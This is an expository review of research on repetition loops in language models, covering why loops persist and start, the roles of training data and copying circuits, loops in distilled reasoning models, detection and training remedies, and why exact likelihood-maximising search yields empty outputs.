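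In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how repeating a sentence changes the probability of its tokens. They repeated each sentence 100 times, fed the result to a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. They tested 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words. In all three sets, one earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. The average probability kept rising with further copies until it levelled off.

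The researchers supplied the copies themselves, so this rise is a property of the model's probabilities and would occur under any decoding rule. Greedy decoding contributes by tending to write sentences with a high initial probability, whose probability rose faster and further than that of the random strings. In one example, it repeated the same description of a lunar crater's location until the output ended. Only 0.02% of sentences in the Wikipedia training text repeat the previous sentence.

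The newest and longest replication, *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026), repeated English and Chinese sentences up to 200 times in the input of eleven instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. After a single copy, the typical token had a probability above 95%. After 200 copies, the typical log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) of continuing the loop ranged from 6 in one Llama model (odds of about 400 to 1) to 18 in one Gemma model (about 66 million to 1).

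Odds of 400 to 1 are far higher than greedy decoding needs to stay in a loop. As Chen and Wang point out, it stays there as long as each token of the loop is more probable than any other token, and any probability above one half ensures this. Random sampling can still leave the loop if the sampling rule gives another token some chance. Greedy decoding also fails to stop because, at odds of 400 to 1, all the other tokens, including the end token, share only a quarter of one per cent of the probability.

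Self-reinforcement makes a model more likely to continue a pattern, but not necessarily more likely to use the repeated word in other contexts. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, repeated a noun up to 30 times and measured its probability at two places. Immediately after the repeated block, the noun's probability rose with each copy and then levelled off in the three models tested at that position. One clause later, inside a new sentence, its probability rose at first and then fell in all 13 models tested. In Qwen2.5-14B, it peaked at 22% after three copies and fell to 6.5% after thirty. So starting a new sentence can weaken the tendency to repeat the noun, provided that decoding reaches a new sentence.

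Something similar happens in speech models. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) tested two models that listen and talk at the same time. The more times the researchers inserted the word "purple" into the conversation, the more often both models went on to use it.

### How loops begin

Self-reinforcement explains why loops last, but it explains less well why they start, which can depend heavily on a few tokens. In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave a Llama model the openings of Wikipedia articles and generated 200 tokens from each. Under greedy decoding, 26.6% of the outputs fell into repetitive loops, compared with 5.9% under top-p sampling at 0.9. The researchers then replaced the first two tokens of each loop with others from the model's top two candidates and let generation continue, which reduced the rates to 10.8% and 0.7% respectively.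 Most of the loops under greedy decoding could therefore have been avoided at the start by choosing plausible alternatives that it had passed over.

Pruning parts of the network to reduce the compute it needs had the opposite effect. After pruning and some further training, about 63% of greedy outputs became repetitive. Lee and colleagues suggest that where the full model gave two continuations similar probabilities, the pruned model may give one a much higher probability than the other.

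Researchers disagree somewhat about whether a model is uncertain when it starts to loop. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which rising uncertainty moved models from correct facts to invented ones, then to degenerate text, and finally to word-for-word repetition. On this view, a model falls back on repetition when it lacks the knowledge to continue. But Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, found that loops following ordinary text had high probabilities from their first cycle.

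Researchers studied Pythia, a family of models with no post-training, like GPT-2. Under greedy decoding, the 1.4-billion-parameter version fell into repetition after 82% of 16,000 sentence openings. For comparison, they gave the model each looped phrase twice in a row, without the original opening. The model produced the same loops, but it assigned them much lower probabilities at first, which then rose quickly. The two findings may be compatible, since a model can be unsure of the facts but quite sure of the next word.

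### The training objective

Researchers have proposed several causes of repetition. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, attributed it to maximum-likelihood training. Under greedy decoding, their model, trained on Wikipedia, repeated 43% of its word sequences, compared with 0.5% in human text. They saw two flaws in the training objective. It rewards a good fit across the whole distribution, while greedy decoding depends only on which token is most probable. It also trains the model to predict one token at a time from human text, so the model is never corrected for what it does when continuing its own output.

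They reported a second comparison, on human text, where no loop could have started. The model's top prediction repeated one of the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, while the true next word did so 49% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, as with the biased coin, even a perfect model's top predictions can favour common words more than people do.

Their remedy, unlikelihood training, adds a penalty to the usual loss. With $C_t$ for a set of unwanted tokens at step $t$, and $\alpha$ for the strength of the penalty, the loss is

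$$-\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\big(1 - P(c \mid x_{<t})\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary maximum-likelihood loss. The second term grows with the probability the model gives to an unwanted token, from about 0.1 at a probability of 0.1 to 2.3 at 0.9. In the token-level version, the unwanted tokens are all earlier tokens except the correct next one. In the sequence-level version, the model writes a continuation and the loss penalises every token that belongs to a repeated phrase.

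Xu and colleagues compared this with their own method, DITTO, on the same kind of model. DITTO feeds the model a sentence repeated many times and trains it to make each copy less probable than the last. With their setting, a token with probability 0.4 in one copy should have 0.2 in the next and 0.1 in the one after. All results below are for greedy decoding. The last column, MAUVE, measures how closely the generated text resembles human text, with 1 as the best score.

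| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Repeated sentences | Perplexity on human text | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 44.2% | 14.5% | 25.68 | 0.34 |
| Unlikelihood, token level | 28.3% | 7.4% | 26.98 | 0.57 |
| Unlikelihood, both levels | 7.6% | 0.05% | 25.95 | 0.48 |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 2.85% | 24.33 | 0.77 |
| Human text | 1.1% | 0.01% | – | – |

Unlikelihood training at both levels removed most of the repetition, but Xu and colleagues found that the resulting text often had little to do with the prompt. In their repeated-sentence test of the unlikelihood models, the probabilities still rose with each copy, and only DITTO reversed the rise. Unlikelihood training evidently made loops less likely to start but did not remove the mechanism that sustains them.

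The training loss clearly affects repetition, but this doesn't show that maximum likelihood is the root cause, since a penalty can suppress a fault that came from somewhere else. Ordinary training plausibly contributes to repetition by giving a model few examples from which to learn to leave a loop, because human text almost never repeats a sentence twice in a row.

### Repetition in the training data

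Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, looked for the cause in the training data. They sorted the documents in each of five datasets by how often they repeated pairs of words, split each dataset into six equal parts, and trained a separate GPT-2 on each part. Under greedy decoding, models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, and amplified the repetition in their training data more than tenfold.

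Sorting documents this way also sorts them by style and subject, so the researchers tried a more direct intervention. During training on the full datasets, they randomly hid repeated phrases from the model's attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to draw on earlier words, so that the model could rely less on those phrases. Repetition in the output fell substantially.

They also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on different sets of instructions and answers. Before fine-tuning, 47.8% of the word pairs in its greedy output were repeats. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, where 5.5% of word pairs were repeats, reduced this to 15.1%, while fine-tuning on a set made from Wikipedia, where 10.3% were repeats, increased it to 54.1%. Instruction tuning alone therefore doesn't prevent loops. Repetition in the training data may explain the different results, but the two datasets also differ in other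 ways.

This is the best causal evidence for any of the explanations, because the researchers changed the training and observed the result. But hiding repeated phrases both changes what the model gets from its data and deprives the network of practice in copying, so the experiment fits an explanation based on copying circuits about as well as one based on data.

### Words that many other words lead to

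Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, also traced repetition to the language itself, and argued that too many words lead to the same few successors. They defined a word's inflow as the sum of its probabilities after every possible preceding word. Text easily returns to a word with high inflow, and can then repeat the words that followed it before.

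They worked with a simplified model in which each word depends only on the one before. Let $B$ be the table of probabilities that one word follows another, leaving out the end token, $n$ the number of words, and $\zeta$ the share of entries in the table that are above zero. Then $\zeta n$ is the average number of possible successors, and their measure of repetition is

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \operatorname{tr}\!\left(\frac{B^{2k}}{\zeta^k n^k}\right).$$

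The trace, written tr, adds up the chances of returning to the starting word after $2k$ steps. More possible successors make the denominator larger and $R$ smaller. Under greedy decoding every word has exactly one successor, so $\zeta n = 1$ and the denominator is always 1. In a two-word language where "ha" leads to "ho" and "ho" leads to "ha", every term is 2 and the sum is infinite. (Fu and colleagues call $R$ the average repetition probability, but since it can exceed 1, it is really an index.)

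The theory explains why greedy decoding is the worst case. It can't explain self-reinforcement, because if the next word depends only on the last one, the tenth copy of a sentence is exactly as probable as the second. Fu and colleagues extended their result to models whose probabilities differ slightly from those of the simplified model, but the rises in probability that Xu and colleagues measured are too sharp for that extension to cover.

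They merged high-inflow word pairs into single words, which reduced repetition. Li and colleagues later found that merging only the pairs that were also repetitive worked as well as the full method, while merging the same number of random high-inflow pairs did not. Inflow seems to have mattered mainly where it coincided with repetition in the data.

### Copying circuits

Self-reinforcement requires a copying mechanism in the network, and researchers have found a good candidate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, explains it with the sequence A B C A B. One attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, records at each position which token came before it, so the position of C holds the information that B preceded it. At the second B, an induction head in a later layer uses that record to find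 C and makes C more probable as the next token. Every further copy of the sequence gives the induction head another matching position.

In small models made only of attention layers, switching off the induction heads damages the model's ability to use patterns in its input, so the heads contribute causally to that ability. Their role in larger models is less clear. Mahaut and Franzon found two heads in Pythia that supported both loops arising from ordinary text and loops prompted by a phrase given twice. In the loops from ordinary text, these heads became fully active only after two cycles, and many other heads had promoted repetition before then. Something else may start the loop, and the copying heads may contribute once there is a pattern to copy.

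Some neurons also respond to repetition. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) compared the locations of these neurons and the induction heads in three models. Both clustered in similar layers in Gemma-2B, which would fit one system working in stages, but their locations did not match strongly in Pythia-2.8B or LLaMA-3.2-3B. So far, no single circuit explains repetition loops in all models.

### Data or weights?

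The explanations from data and from circuits are compatible, because a network learns its circuits from data. Earlier work suggests that the amount of repetition in the training text helps determine whether induction heads form at all, but it is unclear how far the data determine the outcome. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Zúñiga, 2026) addresses this question by comparing 17 existing models, some of them trained on the same text.

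The test uses a simplified form of greedy decoding. It starts a model with two random tokens, adds the most probable next token, drops the oldest of the three, and repeats the process. Out of 96 random starts, 43% ended up repeating a single token forever with the 160-million-parameter Pythia, compared with 5% with the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo. Both are transformers from the same laboratory, trained on the same collection of text, The Pile. The pattern held for larger versions of each, up to 1 billion parameters for Pythia and 2.7 billion for GPT-Neo.

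In both families, most models reached the same token, the line break. Pythia models kept repeating it, while GPT-Neo models went on to produce other tokens. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the training text may determine which token the models reach, while something in the trained weights determines whether they keep repeating it.

The comparison shows that models of similar size trained on the same text can still differ in this behaviour. It doesn't show why, because the families also differ in their vocabularies, training schedules and other choices. It also doesn't refute Li and colleagues, who changed the training data and saw the output change. A Pythia model trained on a version of The Pile with near-duplicates removed gave almost the same result as the original, 43% against 46%, but it went through much of its smaller dataset a second time, which brought some repetition back into its training.

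The test is also very different from ordinary writing. Adding nine tokens of prompt before the random start changed the results drastically, and nobody has shown that the share predicts loops in normal output. The test is more informative about inflow. The tokens where paths ended had high inflow, but it was higher than is typical of equally common tokens in only one of 13 models.

### What holds for current models

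The most striking figures in this literature are out of date. GPT-2's loop rates, its 37.91% of endless outputs and the 43% of repeated sequences all come from models with under a billion parameters and no post-training. Li and colleagues found that in the OPT family, repetition under greedy decoding fell sharply as models grew to 6.7 billion parameters and then more slowly. The 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a great deal.

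Self-reinforcement has held up much better than the old loop rates. It appeared in all eleven of the instruction-tuned models that Chen and Wang tested, though these are small by the standards of 2026. The models also looped in normal use, with the sampling settings their developers recommend, and how often they did so depended heavily on the kind of text. Qwen3-4B looped in none of its prose outputs but in 21% of structured ones, such as tables and lists. Llama-3.1-8B looped in 7% of prose outputs and 16% of structured ones.

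Much larger models can also loop when prompted without their usual chat formatting. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave 16 models, with up to 671 billion parameters, neutral openings such as "Actually," without this formatting. Under top-p sampling at 0.9, the share of outputs that fell into repetition ranged from 1.9% for the DeepSeek family to 10.3% for Qwen. More than 96% of the repetitive outputs continued to the length limit.

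These last two studies used sampling, so they don't measure how often the largest current assistants would loop under greedy decoding. Users can't test this on some of those assistants, because the developer fixes the temperature at 1. The question is still practical for other models, since greedy decoding is, according to Wang and colleagues, still widely used and commonly available through the standard interfaces to language models.

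## Loops in reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. Loops had become rare in many instruction-tuned models but returned in reasoning models, and the most likely cause is the text that reasoning models learn from. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* that chains of thought are full of restating, checking and backtracking. All of these return to an earlier point in the work, so a model trained on such text gives a fair probability to going back at almost any moment.

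Developers train many smaller reasoning models by distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the chains of thought of a larger "teacher". A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop as often as the teacher, so any extra looping must come from something the student failed to learn.

### Loops on competition problems

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. They generated 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 (greedy decoding) to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens and no penalty for repetition. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 words or word pieces (a 30-gram) at least 20 times.

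| Model | Looping responses under greedy decoding |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B (teacher of OpenThinker3) | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

Under a looser definition of looping, a 10-gram repeated ten times, QwQ-32B's rate would have been 49%, but nearly all the extra cases the researchers inspected were harmless, such as a formula that the working needed many times. Greedy decoding gives almost the same text on every run, so the 20 responses at temperature 0 add little to the sample. In effect, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on about 18 of the 60 problems and its teacher on two or three, which is still a large gap.

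Most models looped more often on harder problems. The researchers ranked the problems by each model's accuracy at temperature 0.8, then compared greedy responses on the hardest 20 and the easiest 20. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of responses to the hard problems and 13% to the easy ones. The two Phi-4 models looped more often on the easy problems, because they often found the answer, presented it, and then repeated sentences like "We'll produce answer in plain text" until they reached the limit.

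### When the right step is hard to learn

Pipis and colleagues call their first mechanism risk aversion, though it requires only arithmetic and no attitude to risk. Suppose that at some point in a solution, the teacher takes the right next step with probability 0.7 and goes back to restate something with probability 0.3. Greedy decoding from the teacher would always move forward. But the right step differs from problem to problem. Say there are five equally common kinds of problem, each with its own right step, and the student cannot tell them apart. It must then use the same probabilities for all five kinds: $q_0$ for going back and $q_1, \dots, q_5$ for the five steps. Its average training loss is

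$$-0.3\log q_0 \;-\; \frac{0.7}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\log q_i.$$

A sum like this is smallest when each probability equals the weight in front of its logarithm, so maximum-likelihood training leads to $q_0 = 0.3$ and $q_i = 0.14$. Going back is now the most probable single step, so greedy decoding takes it. If that returns the student to the same point, it goes back again.

In general, if the teacher goes back with probability $p$ and the student confuses $n$ steps, each of them gets $(1-p)/n$, and going back wins whenever

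$$n > \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

Three confusable steps are enough to start a loop when $p = 0.3$, but it takes twenty when $p = 0.05$. The more often the training text goes back, the less confusion it takes to start a loop, which fits the difference between reasoning models and instruction-tuned ones.

A step in real working is a stretch of text, but greedy decoding chooses one token at a time. If all five right steps began with "Let", that token would have probability 0.7 and greedy decoding would move forward, though perhaps with the wrong step. The argument therefore applies most directly when the competing steps begin with different tokens.

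Something similar happened in a real model on an AIME problem about splitting twelve letters into pairs. Under greedy decoding, the student, OpenThinker3-1.5B, correctly counted the possible pairings, then repeated endlessly that the letters of each pair are in alphabetical order. The researchers cut the text just before the final loop and had both the student and its teacher continue it greedily, five times each. The student looped every time and the teacher never did. They also sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and asked GPT-5 which ones contained a useful insight. GPT-5 picked 34 of the teacher's and one of the student's. The student clearly gave too little probability to moving forward, but the test doesn't show that it had spread that probability over steps it couldn't tell apart.

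### The star-graph experiments

The researchers built an artificial task so that they could study the mechanism while counting every possible step. In a star graph, several spokes lead out from a hub, each ending in a different leaf. A separate start node leads to the hub. The model reads a list of the connections, the start and the goal (one of the leaves), then writes a walk to the goal with one token per node. Only the choice at the hub is difficult, since every other node has a single way forward. In the training walks, each step moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3.

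Under greedy decoding, a transformer with 85 million parameters often moved back and forth between the start and the hub of graphs with five spokes of four steps each. It reached the goal in 5.48% of graphs, compared with 20% for choosing a spoke at random. When the researchers shortened the spokes to two steps, the model could learn which spoke to take, and greedy decoding reached the goal almost every time without looping. Greedy decoding therefore produced loops only where the model had failed to learn the right step.

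The loops returned in smaller networks. On a slightly harder version of the short-spoke task, the 12-layer model never jumped back from the hub under greedy decoding, while a 2-layer model did so about 10 times per graph and a 1-layer model about 53 times. Both small models also gave jumping back too much probability. With every walk counted equally, the average was 0.36 for the 2-layer model and 0.53 for the 1-layer model, instead of 0.3. The arithmetic above doesn't predict this excess, so confusion between steps is only part of the reason small models loop.

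Self-reinforcement can make such loops harder to leave, and a model can learn it from very little text. The researchers trained another model on a set of walks in which one in a thousand only looped between the start and the hub. This model behaved much like the previous one at the beginning of a walk, but once it started looping, its probability of jumping back rose towards 1.

### Correlated errors

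Loops can also arise when no step is hard to learn. In a second version of the task, the training walks follow one of the five spokes, chosen at random, to its leaf and return to the start if that leaf is not the goal. The ideal probability for each spoke is 0.2, and the trained model's probabilities had only small errors. If those errors had varied independently from one visit to the next, greedy decoding would have tried different spokes and soon found the goal.

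The errors persisted. The same spoke ranked first on 80% of consecutive visits to the hub, compared with about 20% if the rankings had been unrelated. Greedy decoding took its most-visited spoke about 12 times on average and reached the goal in only 44% of graphs. At the higher temperatures tested, accuracy was about 99%.

Self-reinforcement could explain why the top spoke stayed on top, since each visit might make the next more probable. It does not readily explain why the second-ranked spoke also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, because greedy decoding does not take the second choice. Pipis and colleagues conclude that transformers tend to make errors that persist over time.

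The researchers removed these loops by lowering the probability of each visited spoke by 0.1 in the training text, so that the walks slightly favoured unvisited spokes. Greedy decoding then never revisited a spoke and always reached the goal.

The two mechanisms can also combine, so that the most probable choice is the spoke that has just failed. Suppose there are ten spokes, and the training walks choose the right one with probability 0.5 and each of four wrong ones with probability 0.125. A student that can't identify the right spoke can still see from the walk so far which wrong spoke it has just tried. Its best prediction gives that spoke 0.125 and divides the other 0.875 equally among the remaining nine, or about 0.097 each. A model trained on such walks reached the goal in 15% of graphs under greedy decoding and 80% at temperature 1.

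OpenThinker3-1.5B showed a similar pattern on a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It repeatedly made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake. When the models continued from the first contradiction at temperature 0.7, the teacher corrected the error in all 50 samples and the student in 19. Later in the response, the student fell into another loop. When the researchers gave the teacher the text up to that point, all five of its greedy continuations looped too. Apparently, even a better model can get stuck when the text it is continuing is already looping.

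These experiments show that each mechanism can cause loops, but not how much either contributes in real models. The star graph has one token per step, a known set of choices and at most one hard decision. Real reasoning has none of these properties, and several mechanisms may act at once. The researchers also corrected an error in how the artificial experiments handled padding, the filler tokens that make training examples equal in length. Retraining the models changed some results but not the main conclusions, and the error did not affect the AIME tests.

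### Why chains stay long at higher temperatures

Raising the temperature removes most exact loops, which is one reason the makers of reasoning models recommend sampling. But in the AIME tests, both OpenThinker3 students wrote substantially longer responses than their teacher at high temperatures, even though they hardly looped.

In the earlier example, the teacher takes the right step with probability 0.7 and the student with probability 0.14. If every other choice leads back to the same point, then under plain sampling the teacher gets past it after $1/0.7 \approx 1.4$ visits on average and the student after $1/0.14 \approx 7$. Randomness lets the student escape eventually, but it doesn't make the right step more probable.

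In a version of the hard star-graph task whose training walks sometimes try wrong spokes, the model's outputs at temperature 1 averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner, and it reached the goal in only 72% of graphs. When the errors were small and persistent, its outputs were about as short as a perfect learner's, at 29.6 tokens compared with 29.9. Pipis and colleagues therefore regard temperature as a reasonable remedy for small errors but only a stopgap for large ones.

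This result is relevant beyond loops because it identifies a source of excess length that remains when the decoding rule changes. Reinforcement learning can also lengthen reasoning, but OpenThinker3's developers trained it by distillation. The comparison with QwQ-32B is loose, though, because the students are 5 to 20 times smaller and may need more attempts at problems that are easy for the teacher.

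*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) compared models with quantised copies, whose weights are stored at lower precision to save memory. Across mathematics, coding and science questions, aggressive quantisation made the models less accurate and their chains of thought longer.

The extra length often helps little. *Know When to Stop* (2026) found that the model Nemotron-4B's responses to hard problems fell into two groups. Those under 2,000 tokens were correct 88% of the time, and those of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens were correct 0.6% of the time. The long responses presumably include those to the hardest problems, so the length itself may not have caused the failures.

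Sampling can also leave looser loops, in which a model repeatedly resumes from a point that its working has already shown to be wrong. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) measured the share of failed attempts at AIME 2025 problems that contained such loops. For the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 student, the share was 83% under greedy decoding and 48% under top-p sampling. For the 7-billion-parameter student, it was 52% and 38%.

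Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, tested Qwen3-0.6B on 18 grade-school maths problems with a limit of 1,024 tokens. At temperature 0.2, no response contained an exact loop, but 13 ran out of tokens while the model kept returning to the same step in slightly different words. With its thinking mode turned off, the model never looped. The test was very small, but the difference is what one would expect if loops start in the chain of thought.

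### Circular reasoning

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied how a looser loop turns into an exact one. They built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to provoke loops, including long divisions, puzzles and logical paradoxes, with an instruction to skip no steps. They distinguished numerical loops, in which digits recur, from statement loops, in which sentences recur. The table gives some of their results under sampling.

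| Model | Type | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-base | Base | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 19.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | Reasoning | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Reasoning | 19.1% | 37.1% |
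| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Reasoning | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | Reasoning | 4.4% | 0.3% |

The researchers chose tasks that tend to cause loops, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday use. The comparison between models is more useful. Numerical loops were about as common in base and instruction-tuned models as in open reasoning models, but statement loops were rare outside reasoning models. The rise in statement loops from 1.7% in Qwen3-8B-base to 10.4% in Qwen3-8B is good evidence that reasoning training makes them more common, because the two models come from the same family.

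Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict the AIME results. This may be because adding statement and numerical loops together hides the trend. In their data, statement loops became less common with size in both families in the table, while numerical loops became more common in Qwen3. Factors other than size also matter, since DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, another small distilled model, had statement loops in only 6.3% of responses.

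The researchers then examined the internal activations of two of the models, mainly DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and used them to sort the sentences of looping responses into 200 groups. Before any exact repetition, differently worded sentences were already cycling through the same few groups. Words such as "But" and "Wait", which often open a new attempt, became unusually frequent at this stage and received more of the model's attention. Once exact repetition began, the activations for the same word became almost identical from one cycle to the next.

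The study also suggests why such loops last. Attention in these models concentrates on the first few tokens and the most recent ones, so when the recent text is all repetition, the model has little else to draw on. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers observed the attention without altering it, so the concentration could be either a cause or a result of the loop.

Because the activations change before the words repeat, a program can try to detect a loop early. A simple classifier gives each sentence a score $x_i$, which is higher when the activations resemble those of a loop. The program then keeps a running total,

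$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r),$$

where $r$ is the typical score in normal working. A single odd sentence soon drops out of the total, but a series of them pushes it up, and the program raises an alarm if the total stays above a threshold for several sentences. Across eight models, it caught 64% to 76% of statement loops early, on average 1,300 to 1,900 tokens before the exact repetition began.

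It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal responses. About half the responses in the test looped. If only 5% did, about seven out of eight alarms would be false, at a detection rate of 76% and a false-alarm rate of 28%. That is too many for a program that stops the model at every alarm, but might be acceptable for one that only prompts the model to try another approach. *Word Salad Chopper* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) also used a simple classifier on the model's activations, but to detect useless repetition that had already started. It cuts the repetition off and prompts the model to continue from there.

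### Training models not to loop

Developers can also change the probabilities that lead into a loop. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026) describes one method. Developers let a model generate text at low temperature and find the token where each loop's first repeat begins. They then train the model to prefer other tokens that were already plausible under its own probabilities at that point, while keeping the rest of those probabilities almost unchanged. This reduced looping from 10.2% of responses to 1.4% in an early version of Liquid AI's 2.6-billion-parameter model, and from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding.

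The method also works on much larger models. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, gives loop rates after each stage of training, averaged over temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Fine-tuning on a mixture rich in reasoning traces raised the average rate across six models from 8.2% to 13.8%. The smallest model then looped in 31.1% of responses and the largest in 5.4%. Liquid AI's method cut the average to 1.2%, which fell to 0.6% after reinforcement learning.

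The repair also made looping rare at low temperatures. Before it, the 7-billion-parameter Jais model looped in 18.8% of responses at temperature 0.1 and 7.7% at 0.6. Afterwards, the rate was between 1.1% and 1.9% at every temperature tested. Near-greedy decoding alone is therefore not enough to cause frequent loops.

Liquid AI reports that after the repair, its two test models scored best with near-greedy decoding and did worse as the temperature approached 1. Much of the benefit of randomness in these models seems to have come from escaping loops, whereas developers have often assumed that randomness helps reasoning models by letting them explore more solutions.

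Removing exact repeats does not necessarily get a model unstuck. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) used a different method, editing the network directly to suppress repetition. In models of 26 and 31 billion parameters, difficult factual questions then often led to endless self-correction instead. Suppressing repetition, the paper notes, "cannot supply a missing fact". In one response, the model spent thousands of tokens proposing and rejecting versions of a single television episode's title.

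## Why a more thorough search gives shorter output

Greedy decoding produces loops that make output too long. But it only roughly approximates likelihood-maximising decoding. A search that comes closer to the mode, the most probable complete output, usually returns too little text, and often none at all.

Each added token multiplies an output's probability by a number below 1, and so lowers it. Suppose a model gives the end token a probability of 0.001 at the first position, so that one sample in a thousand is empty, and the most probable good answer has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.6. The probability of that answer is $0.6^{20}$, or about 0.00004, which makes the empty answer about 27 times as probable. The mode is therefore the empty answer, even though 999 samples in 1,000 contain text. At 0.6 per token, any answer of 14 or more tokens is less probable than the empty one.

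Greedy decoding never finds this empty answer, because it takes the token with probability 0.6 at the first step and cannot go back. Beam search finds it only if the beam is wide enough. If the end token is the 40th most probable first token, a beam of width 10 drops it immediately, but a beam of width 100 keeps the empty answer as a finished candidate. After 14 more tokens, every other candidate is less probable than the empty answer. This is search length bias, the tendency of likelihood-maximising search to return output of the wrong length, usually too short.

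### Exact search in translation

Translation researchers encountered the problem first. According to *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of decoding methods, Koehn and Knowles reported in 2017 that wide beams made translations worse by favouring shorter ones. Even a wide beam only approximates the search for the mode, the model's single most likely output. Nobody knew what the mode looked like until Stahlberg and Byrne found a way to compute it in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019).

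Their method works because adding tokens can only lower an output's probability. The program first runs beam search and records the probability of the best translation found. It then explores the possible translations one branch at a time, always trying the end token first, and abandons a branch as soon as its probability falls below that of the best complete translation so far. In an example from Yoshida (2023), *Making the Most of your Model*, the search has found a complete translation with probability 1/5,000, so it can discard any partial translation less probable than that and all its continuations. Each time the search finds a better complete translation, this threshold rises and it can discard more. The best complete translation found by the end of the search is certain to be the mode.

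Stahlberg and Byrne applied this to a standard transformer translating 2,169 English news sentences into German. The length column gives the length of the output divided by that of the human translations, so 1.00 means the output is the right length overall.

| Search | BLEU | Length | Mode missed | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
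| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half the sentences, the model's most probable translation (the mode) was empty. Beam search did well only because it usually failed to find the mode, and even with a beam of 100 it missed the mode for 53.6% of sentences. The problem was worst for long sentences, and the mode was empty for almost all those of more than 40 tokens. Other network designs had the same problem to different degrees. The strongest system in the study, a larger transformer, had empty modes for 25.8% of sentences.

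Forbidding the empty output helped only a little. When the researchers required each translation to be more than a quarter as long as its source, many of the new most probable translations were still only 30% to 50% as long. The empty translation is the extreme case of a bias towards short ones.

### Empty answers from language models

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, extended exact search to models more than 20 times larger by saving enough memory to run the search on a single graphics processor. They used 1,000 instructions from a public dataset to test LLaMA-7B, Meta's base model with 7 billion parameters, and Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of it that other developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They also tested a Chinese-to-English translation model and a small GPT-2 they had fine-tuned to write the last sentence of a five-sentence story.

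| Model | Inputs with an empty mode | Average probability of an empty output |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 70.7% | about 1 in 9,000 |
| Alpaca | 16% | about 1 in 56,000 |
| Guanaco | 7.7% | about 1 in 400,000 |
| Translation model | 57.7% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| GPT-2, story endings | 28.7% | about 1 in 2,000 |

The averages are geometric means. Sampling from these models would almost never produce an empty output. GPT-2 gave the empty output a higher probability than LLaMA-7B did, yet had far fewer empty modes, presumably because it only had to write one short sentence, and each added token lowers an output's probability.

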